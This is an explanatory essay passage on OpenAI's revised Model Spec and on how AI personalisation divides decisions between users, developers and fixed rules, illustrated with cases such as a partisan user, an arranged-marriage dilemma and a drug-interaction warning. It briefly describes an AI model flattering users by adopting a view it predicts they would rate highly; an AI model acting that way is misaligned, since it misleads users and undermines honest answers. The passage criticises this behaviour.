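In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

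Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version drops most of OpenAI's detailed style rules because the company thinks style should depend on the user's language, culture and individual preferences. The new version is stricter on contested questions. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. In an example in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have said they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view.

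Under this rule, even if a model could predict with high accuracy that a Democrat would rate a one-sided answer more highly, OpenAI wouldn't count that prediction as a request for one. The rule applies to predictions based on group membership as well as personal data, and it directly guards against flattery.

Other examples in Clubic's account concern third parties and conflicts within one person. If a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, the model can plan a birthday outing without alcohol, but it shouldn't mention his sobriety in the invitation. If a user once asked the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake, the model asks once whether they're sure and goes ahead if they confirm. Reminding the user of the earlier preference but following the present one is a sensible way to handle the conflict.

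However, these cases are fairly easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec (CNA, *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*). And the company still makes the final decision on the boundaries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe such power over what counts as truth and good behaviour as "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and call for regulators and the public to have a larger role.

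### Which decisions belong to whom?

The table shows who would decide under each position. Few people defend the group average as a complete theory, but ordinary RLHF comes close to it when developers add no other rules.

| | Style and length | Contested moral questions | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded personalisation | The user | The user, with safeguards | A fixed rule |
| Group average | The majority of the group | The majority of the group | The majority, even if it permits the harm |
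| Negotiated norms | The user, within the norms of the system's role | The user, whom the system helps to think it through | A standard that those affected could accept |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The user | The user, who gets several sides unless they request one | A boundary that OpenAI sets |

Three of the four positions let users decide matters of style but not matters of harm to others. The cases in the middle column are harder. Consider a woman who asks whether to accept an arranged marriage, one of the dilemmas in Jeripity Venkata's study. If she has said that her family's wishes matter a lot to her, bounded personalisation would allow the assistant to start its advice from those wishes. The norm of a good assistant would require it to leave the choice open and make sure she has considered the alternatives. These two approaches are compatible. The average opinion in her country might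 help the assistant anticipate what her relatives will say, but it is a poor reason for telling her what to do, because she is the one who would be married.

If her father asks how to make her accept after she has refused, the subject is the same but the decision now belongs in the last column. Her refusal settles it, whatever her father prefers, and would still settle it if a survey found that most of his compatriots agreed with him.

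A single answer can also involve both style and safety. When Rosa asks about two medicines, a general reminder to consult a doctor is padding, and the system can omit it because she dislikes it. A warning that the two drugs interact dangerously is safety-critical, so under Gârbacea's rule the system includes it whatever Rosa prefers, though it can be half a line long for a retired pharmacist.
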